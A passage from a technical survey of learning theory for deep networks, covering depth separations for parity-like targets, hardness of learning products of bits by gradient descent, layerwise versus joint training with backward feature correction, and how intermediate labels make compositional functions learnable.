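If the weights can be larger, two layers are enough to represent the target. The product of k bits depends only on their sum s, because the number of bits equal to −1 is (k − s)/2 and the product is +1 when that number is even. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, wrote out a two-layer network of k + 1 ReLU neurons that computes the product (also called a parity) exactly:

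(k + 1 − s)₊ − 4(k − 1 − s)₊ + 8(k − 3 − s)₊ − 12(k − 5 − s)₊ + …,

where (z)₊ is the ReLU of z. If every bit is +1, then s = k and only the first term is nonzero, so the output is 1. With one −1 the output is 3 − 4 = −1, and with two it is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1. A deep quadratic function is a weighted sum of d − 1 such products. At d = 1,024, a two-layer ReLU network with 11,263 neurons therefore represents it without error.

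This ReLU network breaks two conditions of the lower bound, smoothness and the norm limit. A cosine neuron shows that breaking the norm limit alone is enough to avoid the bound. The function cos(π(k − s)/2) is also +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd, so one neuron computes the product of any number of bits. Ren and colleagues use this neuron to convert their trained deep network into a two-layer one. A two-layer network with 1,023 cosine neurons represents the whole target at d = 1,024. It is smooth and has output weights of total length one, so it meets every condition except the norm limit.

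Extra layers reduce the size of the weights needed. A network of cosine neurons can multiply bits in groups, then multiply the results in groups, and so on, while copying the products it has already computed. The table shows the largest weight-matrix norm this construction needs at d = 1,024.

| Depth | Group size in each hidden layer | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 71 |
| 3 | 32 | 12.5 |
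| 6 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 11 | 2 | 2.7 |

With groups of two, the norm stays at 2.7 for every d, but the depth grows with d. With two layers, the construction succeeds with a norm of about 2.2√d. The theorem rules out two-layer norms only up to about d^(1/512), so the smallest norm that works lies somewhere in the wide range between these values. It still shows that a network of fixed depth needs weights that grow with d, while a network whose depth grows with d does not.

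The norm limit is needed for every target in the class. The deep algorithm is efficient only if the target has a polynomial number of products, and a two-layer network can then represent the target with one cosine neuron per product. The weights it needs are at most a power of d, so a learner that could search over all such networks would also need only a polynomial number of examples to determine the target. Any remaining disadvantage of two layers would have to come from training.

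Parkinson and colleagues prove a separation between depths two and three that holds for every value of the norm limit, because larger weights make the two-layer rule need more examples. Proofs with no norm limit use other targets. Safran proves a separation between every pair of neighboring depths without a norm limit, but only for inputs exponentially far from the origin, and does not show that the deeper network can be trained.

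Safran also describes a recent result by Krishnan and Mossel on exact computation with bits. A ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes their function, which depends on a parameter n. Any network that computes it with r layers of width w must have w^r at least on the order of 2^n. For n = 100 and constants set to one, the minimum width is about 10 billion neurons for three layers and 1,024 for ten. The bound holds for weights of any size, but it does not cover networks that only approximate the function.

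### Could gradient descent find the shallow solution?

With standard random starting weights, the norms are of constant size if neighboring layers have similar widths, so the lower bound applies when training begins. To reach the two-layer solution at d = 1,024, training would have to increase hundreds of weights in some neurons from about 0.03 to 1.6, and those weights would have to be on the right inputs.

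Gradient descent struggles to learn products of many bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 10d hidden neurons to predict the product of a random subset of d bits. The networks were wide enough to represent every such product, but at about d = 30 they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They failed because the average gradient barely depends on which subset is correct. At any fixed setting of the weights, its variance across the possible targets is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At d = 30, 2^d is about a billion. The bound holds for every architecture, so extra layers do not help with an isolated product.

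Shoshani and Shamir extended the negative result to a single known target, such as the product of all the bits. They considered a two-layer ReLU network that starts from Gaussian weights and trains on a loss that rewards correlation with the label. Every step follows the exact average gradient plus fresh Gaussian noise as large as the starting weights. The number of steps needed to make any noticeable progress grows exponentially with the number of bits. With d bits, d + 1 neurons and starting weights of variance 1/d, the theorem guarantees failure for about 290 steps when d is 1,024, and for about 220 million when d is 2,048. Shoshani and Shamir left open the squared loss for two-layer networks and ordinary SGD, but conjectured that products are hard to learn for a very broad class of architectures.

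The starting weights matter, though. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer ReLU network learns the product of all d bits if its first-layer weights start at random values of +1 or −1. A single gradient step on the output weights is enough, given on the order of d⁴ neurons, or d² if the ReLU is capped at 5. Each neuron starts with a sum of all the bits, some with their signs flipped, and the flips change the product by at most a factor of −1. The useful features are therefore present before training, and the output layer only has to combine them. These weights lie far outside the norm limit, because each neuron's weight vector has length √d, or 32 at d = 1,024.

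The training still works when the starting weights include small Gaussian noise, of order 1/d, but it fails when they are purely Gaussian. The method also depends on the product including all or almost all of the bits. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for an unknown subset such as half of the bits, SGD with large batches and limited precision fails from any starting distribution that treats the inputs alike. A deep quadratic function includes one product of all the bits, but also products of a half, a quarter or an eighth of them, which resemble this hard case. Gradient descent can learn its products of two or four bits efficiently because they contain so few bits.

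Neither the negative nor the positive results settle the case of a deep quadratic function, because its smaller products provide clues to the larger ones. By the leap measure from the theory of ordinary staircases, the function is fairly easy to learn. Its leap is two, because the first pair introduces two new bits and no later product introduces more. For targets with a fixed number of relevant bits, a leap of two would let a two-layer network learn from about d² examples.

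Here, however, all d bits matter, and in that case the leap can be misleading. Ren and colleagues describe a function that contains every single bit and the product of half of them. Its leap is one, since the large product introduces no new bits, but a network that has learned the single bits still doesn't know which half to multiply. Learning the product is therefore essentially as hard as learning it in isolation. A deep quadratic function lies between these cases. A network can learn from its pairs which bits belong together, but it can learn which pairs belong together only from the fourfold products, and a two-layer network has no later layer in which to multiply the pairs it has found.

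A two-layer network might therefore learn a deep quadratic function by growing its weights past the norm limit, or gradient descent might stall after the first few levels. Ren and colleagues report no experiments, although comparing networks of different depths at d = 16 or 32 would be easy. The open problems they list are training all layers together, using more standard architectures and relaxing the conditions of the lower bound.

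## Does training all layers together do more than training them one at a time?

Ren, Wang and Lee's algorithm trains each layer and then freezes it, as do the procedures in most of the proofs so far. Practitioners usually train all layers together. After each batch, backpropagation carries an error signal from the output down through every layer and all the weights are updated, so a lower layer can keep adjusting to what the upper layers have learned. In Dandi and colleagues' simulations on Gaussian targets, joint and layer-by-layer training gave similar errors. On other targets, freezing a layer too early can make its mistakes permanent.

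### An error that freezing makes permanent

The three-layer example with the target h = p + p² − 1 contained such a mistake. Its first training stage produced z = p + 0.28s, where s is the scaled squared length of the input, instead of the hidden feature p. The last layer could not correct this error.

Joint training can remove the unwanted term. Suppose the last layer has learned g(z) = z + z² − 1 and the lower layers output z = p + c·s for some coefficient c. If p and s are treated as independent Gaussian variables, the squared error is

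5c² + 3c⁴.

At c = 0.28 this is 0.41, compared with a total variance of 3, and its only minimum is at c = 0. When the lower layers trained alone, the best c was 0.28 because they had to account for as much of p² as a quadratic function can. Once the last layer accounts for p², gradient descent on the same lower weights moves c back to zero.

### Backward feature correction

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, gave this effect its name and proved that it lets very deep networks learn certain targets. Each target is itself a deep network whose activation function is the square. It starts from the inputs and their squares. Each later layer forms weighted sums of earlier outputs and squares them, so the degree doubles at every level: four at level two, eight at level three, 16 at level four. A layer receives the output of the layer directly below it and, through skip connections,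 the output of at least one layer further down. The label adds up all the levels:

f(x) = α₂S₂(x) + α₃S₃(x) + … + α_L S_L(x),

where S_ℓ is the sum of the neurons at level ℓ. The strengths start at α₂ = 1 and shrink from level to level. The learner is a network of the same form with more neurons per layer.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difficulty with a target that has only two trainable levels:

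f(x) = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + α[(x₁⁴ + x₃)² + (x₂⁴ + x₄)²].

The lower layer should learn x₁⁴ and x₂⁴, which the upper layer needs to build the term in square brackets. But the lower layer can only produce polynomials of degree four, and the bracket has degree eight. If the lower layer trains alone, its features become distorted to fit the bracket as closely as possible. For some input distributions, it learns (x₁² + αx₃²)² and (x₂² + αx₄²)² instead.

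Suppose α is 0.1. If we freeze the lower layer now, x₃² and x₄² stay in its features with a coefficient of 0.1, and the upper layer must use those features. If the lower layer keeps training, the upper layer first fits the bracket using the slightly wrong features, which reduces the unexplained part of the label from 0.1 to about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The lower layer then has less left to fit, so the unwanted coefficient falls to about 0.01. These better features improve the upper layer, and the next round lowers the coefficient to 0.001.

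A lower layer can also learn the right sum from the wrong parts. The functions (x₁² + 2x₂²)²/5 and (2x₁² − x₂²)²/5 add up to exactly x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, but no quadratic function of them together with x₃ and x₄ gives the bracketed term. Allen-Zhu and Li address this with a wider layer that has random starting weights, rather than with correction from above. The wider layer learns many different mixtures of x₁² and x₂², which the upper layer can then combine into x₁⁴ and x₂⁴ separately.

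The decreasing strengths keep the corrections small. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that when the first ℓ levels have trained as far as they can, the error in the features at a lower level ℓ′ is about α_{ℓ+1}/α_{ℓ′}. If levels two to five have strengths 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the error in the level-two features is about 0.1 when only level two trains, 0.01 after level three joins and 0.001 after level four joins. If all levels were equally strong, the lower layers would start with badly wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li cite their earlier experiments, in which deep networks failed to learn hierarchically without this gap in strength between levels.

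They argue that natural data has such a gap. A network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, while going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point.

### What the theorem leaves open

In the main theorem, the deep learner reaches any error ε with a number of examples and training steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. The depth L may grow with d, but more slowly than log log d, which is only 2.6 when d is a million. A kernel method needs at least about d^(2^(L−1)) examples, which is 10¹⁶ when d = 100 and L = 4. Allen-Zhu and Li proved a similar lower bound for two-layer networks whose activation functions are polynomials of degree up to 2^L.

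They believe that layerwise training fails on these targets, and they know of no simple alternative to training all layers together that learns them in polynomial time, even to an error of d^(−0.01). But they proved no lower bound for layerwise training, and the two-level example is a thought experiment about what a lower layer could learn under some input distribution, so a cleverer layerwise method might still work.

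The training procedure also differs from ordinary joint training. It adds one layer at a time, each when the loss falls below a preset threshold. The important difference from layerwise training is that it keeps training all the earlier layers. Every layer has a wide set of weights and a narrow copy initialized by a matrix decomposition, and a penalty keeps the two consistent. The procedure also adds a little noise to the gradients, caps very large activations and finds the strengths α by trying many values. In Allen-Zhu and Li's image experiments, adding layers in stages gave almost the same accuracy as training every layer from the start.

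### When layerwise training is enough

For tree-structured data, Ren, Dandi and colleagues required a lower layer to receive a clean signal, meaning that the layer does not absorb structure belonging to higher levels. They point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's targets satisfy the other two conditions but not this one, which is why Allen-Zhu and Li's proof needs backward correction and a specialized algorithm.

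Whether the higher levels distort a lower layer's training signal depends on how they overlap with what that layer can fit. In the hierarchy of ±1 products, every product is uncorrelated with every other, so the first layer's best fit consists of exactly the true pair products, with no distortion from the larger ones. All the levels of that target have equal strength, so the gap in strength that Allen-Zhu and Li need is unnecessary when there is no such distortion.

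The Gaussian targets lie in between. In the three-layer example, the unwanted coefficient shrinks as 1/√d, so layerwise training reaches any fixed accuracy once d is large enough. At a given d, though, layerwise training leaves an error that only correction can remove, and in a deeper network such errors could accumulate from layer to layer.

A network's designer can sometimes make the signal clean. Ren, Dandi and colleagues note that limiting what each layer can express, or changing the training algorithm, may stop a layer from fitting the higher levels. This requires knowing something about the target, such as the degree of each step.

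### Features that only the upper layers reveal

Contamination comes from too much signal, but a lower feature can also have too little signal. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues' spectral procedure selects each layer's features by their relationship with the label, then keeps that layer fixed. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) adds a second pass that revisits the layers from the top down and uses what the upper layers have learned to search again for lower features.

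For example, suppose u₁, u₂ and v are independent features, each ±1, and the label is

y = u₁u₂ + u₁u₂v.

The label y is 2u₁u₂ when v = 1 and zero when v = −1. A layer trained to detect features or pairs of features correlated with the label learns u₁ and u₂, because the average of y·u₁u₂ is one. It does not learn v, because the averages of y·v, y·u₁v and y·u₂v are all zero. Once an upper layer has computed u₁u₂, however, the signal it sends back can involve y multiplied by u₁u₂, and the average of y·u₁u₂·v is one. The lower layer can then learn v if it is still being trained, but a layerwise procedure would already have frozen it.

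This is the staircase mechanism, except that the earlier step is in a higher layer than the later one. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* reports a drastic advantage over layerwise training when a lower feature is undetectable at first. The paper analyzes a spectral approximation to training, so it identifies a mechanism that joint gradient descent could use but doesn't prove that gradient descent uses it.

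### Training every layer at once on nested patches

A more direct test is to analyze joint gradient descent itself. Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, did this in July for a target resembling a convolutional network, which Oymak and Soltanolkotabi had introduced in 2021. With two levels and d = 100, each input consists of 100 patches of 100 Gaussian numbers. The target is

aᵢ = φ(θ₁ · patchᵢ) for each patch i, and y = φ(θ₂ · a),

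where θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown filters of length one and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The first filter reduces every patch to one number and the second combines those numbers. With K levels, the input has d^K numbers in patches within patches, and the target has only K unknown filters.

Each layer works at its own physical scale on patches that do not overlap, which Bruna calls scale separation. Inputs in different patches are independent, so the outputs that reach the next filter are too. Bruna assumes that each filter spreads its weight over many coordinates, so that sums of these outputs are nearly Gaussian. He also assumes that φ has a linear part.

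In this analysis, all the layers train at the same speed from the start. The algorithm uses each example once and rescales the filters to length one after every step. Let m_j be the overlap between the network's jth filter and the true one. Early in training, m_j grows at a rate proportional to the product of all the other overlaps.

For K = 3 and d = 100, every overlap starts near 0.1, so the signal for each filter is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. As one filter improves, the signal for the other two gets stronger. Bruna proved that this process finds all the filters from about d^(K−1) examples, which is 10,000 here. If the other two filters stayed frozen at their random starting values, the signal would remain 0.01, and a rough calculation suggests the remaining filter would need about d³, or one million, examples. Training the layers together therefore takes about d times fewer examples than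 this simple form of separate training.

The proof must handle nuisance terms that the nonlinearity adds to the relationship between inputs and labels. These terms have size 1/√d, or 0.1 for d = 100, which looks larger than the signal. Bruna showed that they are built from powers of the filters' own coordinates and that, apart from a part proportional to the signal, their effect on training is only about d^(−K/2), or 0.001 for K = 3.

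A spectral method, which averages the inputs weighted by their labels and extracts the filters with matrix calculations, needs about d^⌈K/2⌉ examples.

| Levels K | Inputs at d = 100 | Unknown filter weights | Spectral method | Joint gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 million | 300 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 400 | 10,000 | 1 million |

The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. Joint gradient descent matches the spectral method up to three levels and falls behind at four.

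The guarantee requires the network to have exactly the target's architecture, with one filter per layer and the same φ. Every starting overlap must also be positive and not too small. For K levels, random filters all start with positive overlaps with probability 1/2^K, which is one in eight for three levels. Training must maximize the average product of the network's output and the label, instead of minimizing the squared error.

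The choice of loss matters because squared error also contains the average of the network's squared output. The gradient of that term does not depend on the target, and its size can be about 1/√d. For K = 2 the signal is the same size, but for K = 3 and d = 100 the signal is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for this gradient. Bruna compared the two losses in simulations with d = 16, 32 and 64 and all starting overlaps positive, counting a run as a success if every overlap ended above 0.75.

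| Levels K | Correlation loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 of 30 runs | 27 of 30 runs |
| 3 | 30 of 30 runs | 14 of 30 runs |
| 4 | 14 of 30 runs | 3 of 30 runs |

Dai and Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, a companion paper with the same main title, proved that joint gradient descent on the squared error does work for two levels. Each overlap grows at a rate proportional to the other. Their sum rises quickly while their difference shrinks relative to it, so both layers learn. After about d·(log d)² examples, both overlaps are well above their starting size, and a further d·log(1/ε) examples bring them within ε of one. During joint training, the second layer's input features keep changing and are not Gaussian, a situation that layerwise proofs avoid.

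Dai and Bruna again assume positive starting overlaps and a linear part in both activation functions. In their simulations without the linear part, with φ proportional to z² − 1 and d = 64, the network made no significant progress even with many more than d² examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks do learn with square activations, but every level of their targets contributes directly to the label, while only the top level does in Dai and Bruna's targets.

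The theorem also requires the second activation function to be bounded. The main simulations used GELU, which is unbounded, so this condition may be unnecessary. Dai and Bruna also kept the input at 16,777,216 numbers and arranged it in two, three, four or six levels. Both losses recovered the filters reliably only with two levels. With more levels, the correlation loss still made meaningful progress, while the squared error did much worse. A proof for squared error with three or more levels is an open problem.

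Bruna also proved that depth is necessary for this model in a limited sense. Under further conditions on φ, a two-layer network needs more than d^(C·ε^(−1/p)) neurons to reach squared error ε, where C and p are positive constants. For a fixed error this is a power of d, and the exponent grows as the error shrinks. The result applies to networks with a fixed number of levels and large patches, but images usually require small patches and many levels. Residual networks and transformers also have no scale separation.

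### Layerwise and joint training on images

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for backward correction in image networks. In their main experiment, from 2020, they trained a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They first trained only the lower layers, with the deeper ones switched off, then froze some of those lower layers and trained the rest of the network. The table shows the results when they trained nine layers first, which reached 67.3 percent accuracy on their own.

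| Layers frozen after the first stage | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 9 | 69.8% |
| 7 | 72.3% |
| 5 | 76.2% |
| 3 | 78.6% |
| 1 | 79.9% |
| none | 79.3% |

Freezing all nine layers lowered accuracy by almost ten points, and the network recovered full accuracy only when eight of the nine could change again. The changes were small, with an average correlation of 0.965 between the weights before and after correction. But full training in that comparison included a penalty that kept the lower layers close to their earlier weights, so the correlation shows that a good solution exists near the earlier weights, not that unrestricted training would stay that close.

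Allen-Zhu and Li trained image networks one layer at a time, with a temporary linear classifier on top of each new layer. At moderate width, accuracy stopped improving after about three layers.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the drop in accuracy from freezing lower layers to contamination by higher-level signal. A layer trained alone may also discard information that it cannot use but later layers need. These accuracy results cannot distinguish the two explanations.

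Network width makes a large difference to how training one layer at a time compares with training all layers together. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, compared the two on CIFAR-10. They used self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabeled images by giving similar outputs for altered versions of the same image. They then classified each test image by comparing its features with those of labeled images.

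In four-layer networks, making every layer 32 times wider raised the accuracy of layerwise training by 14.8 points and that of joint training by 8.0. Joint training was better in narrow networks, the two were almost equal at 16 times the base width, and layerwise training was ahead in all three repetitions at 32 times. In eight-layer networks, making the layers 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.0 points for layerwise training and only 0.07 for joint training, which still finished slightly ahead.

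Part of the reversal came from joint training getting worse over time. In one run at the greatest width, its accuracy peaked at 77.4 percent and ended at 75.4, while layerwise training reached 78.3 and stayed near that value. Joint training also reached a lower training loss in these networks, so a lower loss did not guarantee better classification. Mansur and Zylberberg chose the training settings to suit joint training, which makes the layerwise results more convincing. However, each layer was trained with a small two-layer network between it and the loss, so the procedure did not strictly train one layer at a time.

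Wider layers can retain more information, which fits the explanation that narrow layers discard too much. But the experiment does not rule out contamination, and its networks have at most eight layers. Layerwise training remains harder with labels and deeper networks. *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) tested several layerwise methods on networks with eight and 13 convolutional layers. Only its own method, which adds an information-theoretic term to each layer's loss, came close to joint training.

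Updating all the layers at the same time does not help by itself. *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2024) gives every layer its own loss, so no error signal travels down from the layers above. On CIFAR-10, training the layers simultaneously reached 80.60 percent accuracy and training them in sequence reached 80.75 percent, a difference within the margin of error. Any gain from joint training in the other experiments must therefore depend on the error signal from the layers above.

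## When does hierarchy fail to help, and what hints make up for it?

In all the successes so far, the labels contain information about the lower-level features, and the learner builds upward from those features. Some hierarchical targets provide no such signal. A small deep network can represent them, but gradient descent can't find that network unless the training data include some of the intermediate steps.

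### A product of three bits and a product of thirty

The label y = x₁x₂x₃, with random ±1 inputs, can be computed in two stages, by multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then multiplying the result by x₃. Suppose a lower layer has already found u = x₁x₂. Of the eight possible inputs, four have u = +1. The label is +1 for two of these and −1 for the other two, so u alone does not help predict the label. The same is true of every single bit and every other pair.

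A learner trained to multiply three bits soon sees all eight possible inputs and can memorize the answers, but 30 bits have 1.07 billion possible inputs. A tree of 29 multiplications in five stages computes their product, yet a learner that has correctly multiplied 29 of the bits still guesses the answer right only half the time. Ren, Wang and Lee studied a hierarchy of ±1 products that uses the same kind of tree, but its label includes the products from every stage, so learning some of them already improves the learner's predictions.

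### What a gradient can detect

If the label y is the product of an unknown subset of d bits, a weight's gradient depends on y only through the average of y times the sensitivity of the network's output to that weight. The sensitivity is a function of the input, so it is a weighted sum of the 2^d possible products, and the average equals the coefficient of the correct product. The squares of all the coefficients add up to the average squared sensitivity, G², so a typical coefficient has size G/√(2^d). This explains the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues on how much the gradient varies from one target to another.

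The signal's typical size is 0.35G for three bits and 0.00003G for 30 bits. A batch of n examples measures the average with a random error of about G/√n, so detecting the 30-bit signal takes about a billion examples. If the learner knew that the subset contained exactly three of the 30 bits, there would be only 4,060 candidates, and the bound would allow a signal of 0.016G.

The same reasoning limits statistical-query algorithms. Each query returns the average of a chosen function of the input and label, accurate to within a tolerance τ. By the same sum of squares, one query rules out at most about 1/τ² of the candidate products. With τ = 0.01, roughly the precision that 10,000 examples provide, each query rules out at most about 10,000 candidates. Identifying the subset therefore takes at least about 100,000 queries for 30 bits and more than 10²⁶ for 100 bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues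 cite a proof that gradient methods with approximate gradients are statistical-query algorithms, whatever the network's depth.

The hardness argument applies to gradients that are averaged or noisy, as in ordinary training, but not to methods that use individual examples exactly. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD can learn these products in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully designed. These weights do not depend on the subset, but in effect they encode another learning algorithm, which training then runs.

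### Trees of other functions

Products are an extreme case, but Li and Mossel (2025), in *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions*, found a milder form of the problem in most trees of functions with independent inputs. They measured how much of the output survives a small random change to the inputs. Suppose the original and changed values of each input have correlation ρ, and at least a share ε of each function's variance lies outside its best linear approximation. For functions of bits, one level of the tree then reduces the correlation from ρ to at most

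(1 − ε)ρ + ερ².

For the majority vote of three bits, ε is ¼, so a correlation that starts at ρ = 0.9 is at most 0.46 after ten levels and at most 0.05 after twenty. For products of two bits, ε is 1 and each level squares the correlation, so it falls from 0.9 to 0.03 after five levels.

Low-degree polynomials barely change when the inputs change slightly, so they cannot match a function that loses its correlation this quickly. Li and Mossel showed that a polynomial needs a degree exponential in the number of levels to correlate substantially with such a tree. They derived a lower bound for noisy gradient descent on fully connected networks that also grows exponentially with the number of levels.

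But a balanced tree with n inputs has only about log n levels, so for functions like majority the bound is a power of n, and gradient descent could still succeed in polynomial time. If every function in the tree is uncorrelated with each of its inputs, as products are, the bound is exponential in n.

These bounds do not apply to the Random Hierarchy Model because its inputs are not independent. The model generates them all from the label, so groups of neighboring symbols carry information about it. According to Li and Mossel, recent proofs that gradient descent succeeds on similar tree-generated data concern a regime that resembles noise stability.

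### Small networks that no efficient method can learn

Cryptography limits what any efficient algorithm can learn, including algorithms that use individual examples. This limit depends on the widely believed but unproved assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. In 1986, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali used them to build pseudorandom functions. A secret key selects one function from a large family, and a small circuit computes it. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips.

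No efficient algorithm can distinguish a pseudorandom function from a truly random one without its secret key. A learner that predicted the function's output for new inputs even slightly better than chance could make that distinction, so no efficient learner exists. With a 128-bit key, slightly more than 128 examples would usually determine the function for a learner with unlimited computing time. A deep network of moderate size can also compute the function, because a few neurons can imitate each logic gate. So even when a small network fits the data perfectly and there are enough examples to determine the function, there may be no efficient training method that can find it.

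### The claim that every computable function is compositional

Poggio and Fraser (*Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions*, 2024) argued that one property, compositional sparsity, explains the success of deep networks. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it can be built from a polynomial number (in d) of simpler functions, each depending on at most a fixed number of variables. Poggio and Fraser stated that every efficiently computable function has this property. Poggio and Xu (*On efficiently computable functions, deep networks and sparse compositionality*, 2025) restated the claim formally because some earlier statements may have been imprecise. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) and Poggio (*Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, 2025) gave proofs.

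The proof follows a computation step by step. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a tape of cells and a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time. The state of a cell after a step depends only on its own previous state and those of its two neighbors, so a computation of 1,000 steps is a grid of about a million functions with three inputs each. A few neurons can compute each function. For example, the ReLU neuron σ(a + b − 1) outputs one if the bits a and b are both one, and zero otherwise. For functions of real numbers, the number of bits of precision must be fixed first.

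The claim is correct, but it is too general to explain which functions networks can learn, because it also applies to pseudorandom functions and to the product of 30 bits, which gradient descent fails to learn. Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and cite the 1986 result to show that a compact representation does not guarantee efficient learning from inputs and answers. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also distinguishes whether a compositional solution exists from whether SGD reaches it, and reports that networks learn such solutions only within a narrow range of architectures.

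A function can be compositionally sparse without needing a deep network. Poggio gives the product of eight inputs as an example, and says a two-layer network needs exponentially many neurons to compute it. But when the inputs are ±1, Shoshani and Shamir's formula lets a two-layer network compute it with nine neurons.

The property also gives weak guarantees about the number of examples needed when the computation is long. Huang and colleagues bound the error of networks with limited weights but unlimited width. When each step is Lipschitz and takes two inputs, their bound falls as n^(−1/(6L+2)), where n is the number of examples and L is the number of levels. The eight-input tree has L = 3, which gives a rate of n^(−1/20). For a computation with 100 successive levels, the rate is n^(−1/602), so halving the bound takes 2⁶⁰² times as many examples, though the true requirement may be far smaller.

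### Data for every step

Danhofer and colleagues reply that the hardness results concern the worst case, and that networks can learn many compositional functions, such as staircase functions. They also show that an algorithm can learn any efficiently computable function given separate training data for each of the simple functions that make it up. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, refines this condition, saying the data only need to show which few variables each step depends on, as when a model learns to predict the next word.

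Listing intermediate products makes it much easier to learn the product of an unknown subset of 30 bits. Suppose each example also includes the running product after each relevant bit, such as x₃x₇, then x₃x₇x₁₂, and so on. Each new entry is the product of two numbers that appear earlier in the example. At most 58 numbers are available at any step, so there are at most 1,653 pairs to test. A wrong pair matches a random ±1 entry half the time, so the chance that any wrong pair matches in all 20 of 20 examples is below 0.2 percent. The learner can work out each multiplication separately instead of searching a billion subsets.

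Errors can still accumulate when the learner chains the steps together. If each of 100 steps is correct 99 percent of the time and any mistake spoils the result, the final answer is right only 37 percent of the time. For the final answer to be right 99 percent of the time, each step can fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

Poggio also claims that gradient-based optimization avoids the curse of dimensionality because compositional functions need relatively few parameters. The 30-bit product is a counterexample. A two-layer ReLU network with 31 neurons can represent it, but the average gradient contains almost no information about it. Data for the intermediate steps, rather than the small number of parameters, make the product tractable to learn.

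### Labels from every level of a hierarchy

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proved that gradient descent on deep networks can use such data. In this setting each example has many yes-or-no labels. For a photograph, they might include "dark region", "wheel" and "car". The labels form a hierarchy if one can arrange them in levels so that:

- each label at the first level is a simple function of the input;
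- each label at a higher level is a simple function of the labels below it.

A simple function here is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K, with limits on the size of its coefficients and on how close its value may come to zero. Any function of K yes-or-no labels meets this definition. The learner does not know which labels belong to which level.

For fixed K, the theorem guarantees an error of at most ε with a number of examples, network size and training time that are all polynomial in the number of labels, the input dimension, the coefficient limit and 1/ε. The network is residual, so each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. Each layer computes random features of the previous layer's predictions. Training proceeds one layer at a time and adjusts only the weights that combine these features, so every stage is a convex problem.

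The first layer learns the first-level labels, but its outputs may be weak, such as 0.1 where the label is +1. The next level needs inputs close to ±1, so the following layers first sharpen the predictions. For example, a layer can learn to replace each prediction z with 1.5z − 0.5z³. Repeating this turns 0.1 into 0.15, then 0.22, then 0.33, and reaches 0.998 after eight layers. The labels of the next level are then simple functions of the network's outputs.

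The proof guarantees only much slower progress. If every label is the product of two simpler ones and there are a million examples, the proof requires about 1,400 layers for each level of the hierarchy. For ten labels in three levels, the bound on the error falls below one only with more than 10³⁰ examples. Daniely expects that much better bounds are possible.

In Daniely's theorem, the number of levels can grow as a power of the input dimension, but Daniely notes that networks of logarithmic depth could compute all the targets in earlier results of this kind. Any circuit of polynomial size produces a learnable hierarchy if each gate's value is one of the labels. Some of these circuits probably need great depth, though the general claim that long computations cannot be done at low depth is still a conjecture in complexity theory. The theorem does not compare deep networks with shallow ones.

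### Labels from votes over a hidden circuit

Daniely also proposed an explanation for why people's labels might form a hierarchy. In this model, the labeler's brain is a circuit with r levels and d gates per level, where each gate depends on K gates one level down. The labeler can't describe the circuit but can answer many related questions. Each answer, or label, is a majority vote over k randomly chosen gates at one level, some with their signs flipped. With more than about k²d·log|X| labels at every level, where |X| is the number of possible inputs, the labels almost certainly form a hierarchy that the network can learn.

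For example, take d = 100 gates per level, votes over k = 3 gates and inputs of 100 bits. The condition then requires more than about 62,000 labels per level, each of them a vote, and any given gate is included in about 1,900. If the other two gates in a vote contribute random signs, the vote agrees with the given gate three times out of four. About 1,400 of the 1,900 votes therefore match the gate's value, and a weighted sum of all 1,900 recovers it. Every label at the next level is a vote over gates that depend on these recovered values, so it is a simple function of the labels below. This works even if the circuit computes a cryptographic function that would be impossible to learn from its final output alone.

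The theorem requires every training example to have all of its positive labels, which is unrealistic. A photograph of a dog is usually labeled "dog" but not "animal", "fur" and "curved line" as well. Daniely says it is easy to show that some efficient algorithm can learn these hierarchies from one positive label per example, but whether gradient training of a network can do so is an open question. The proof also uses an unusual loss function. Daniely suggests testing whether large sets of real labels form such a hierarchy, but did not do so.

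### Short questions before long ones

Easier examples can also serve as hints. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified version of questions that combine several facts, some given in the question and others learned in training. For example, a model might be given that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then asked when John plays. To answer, it must have learned in training that quarterbacks play football.

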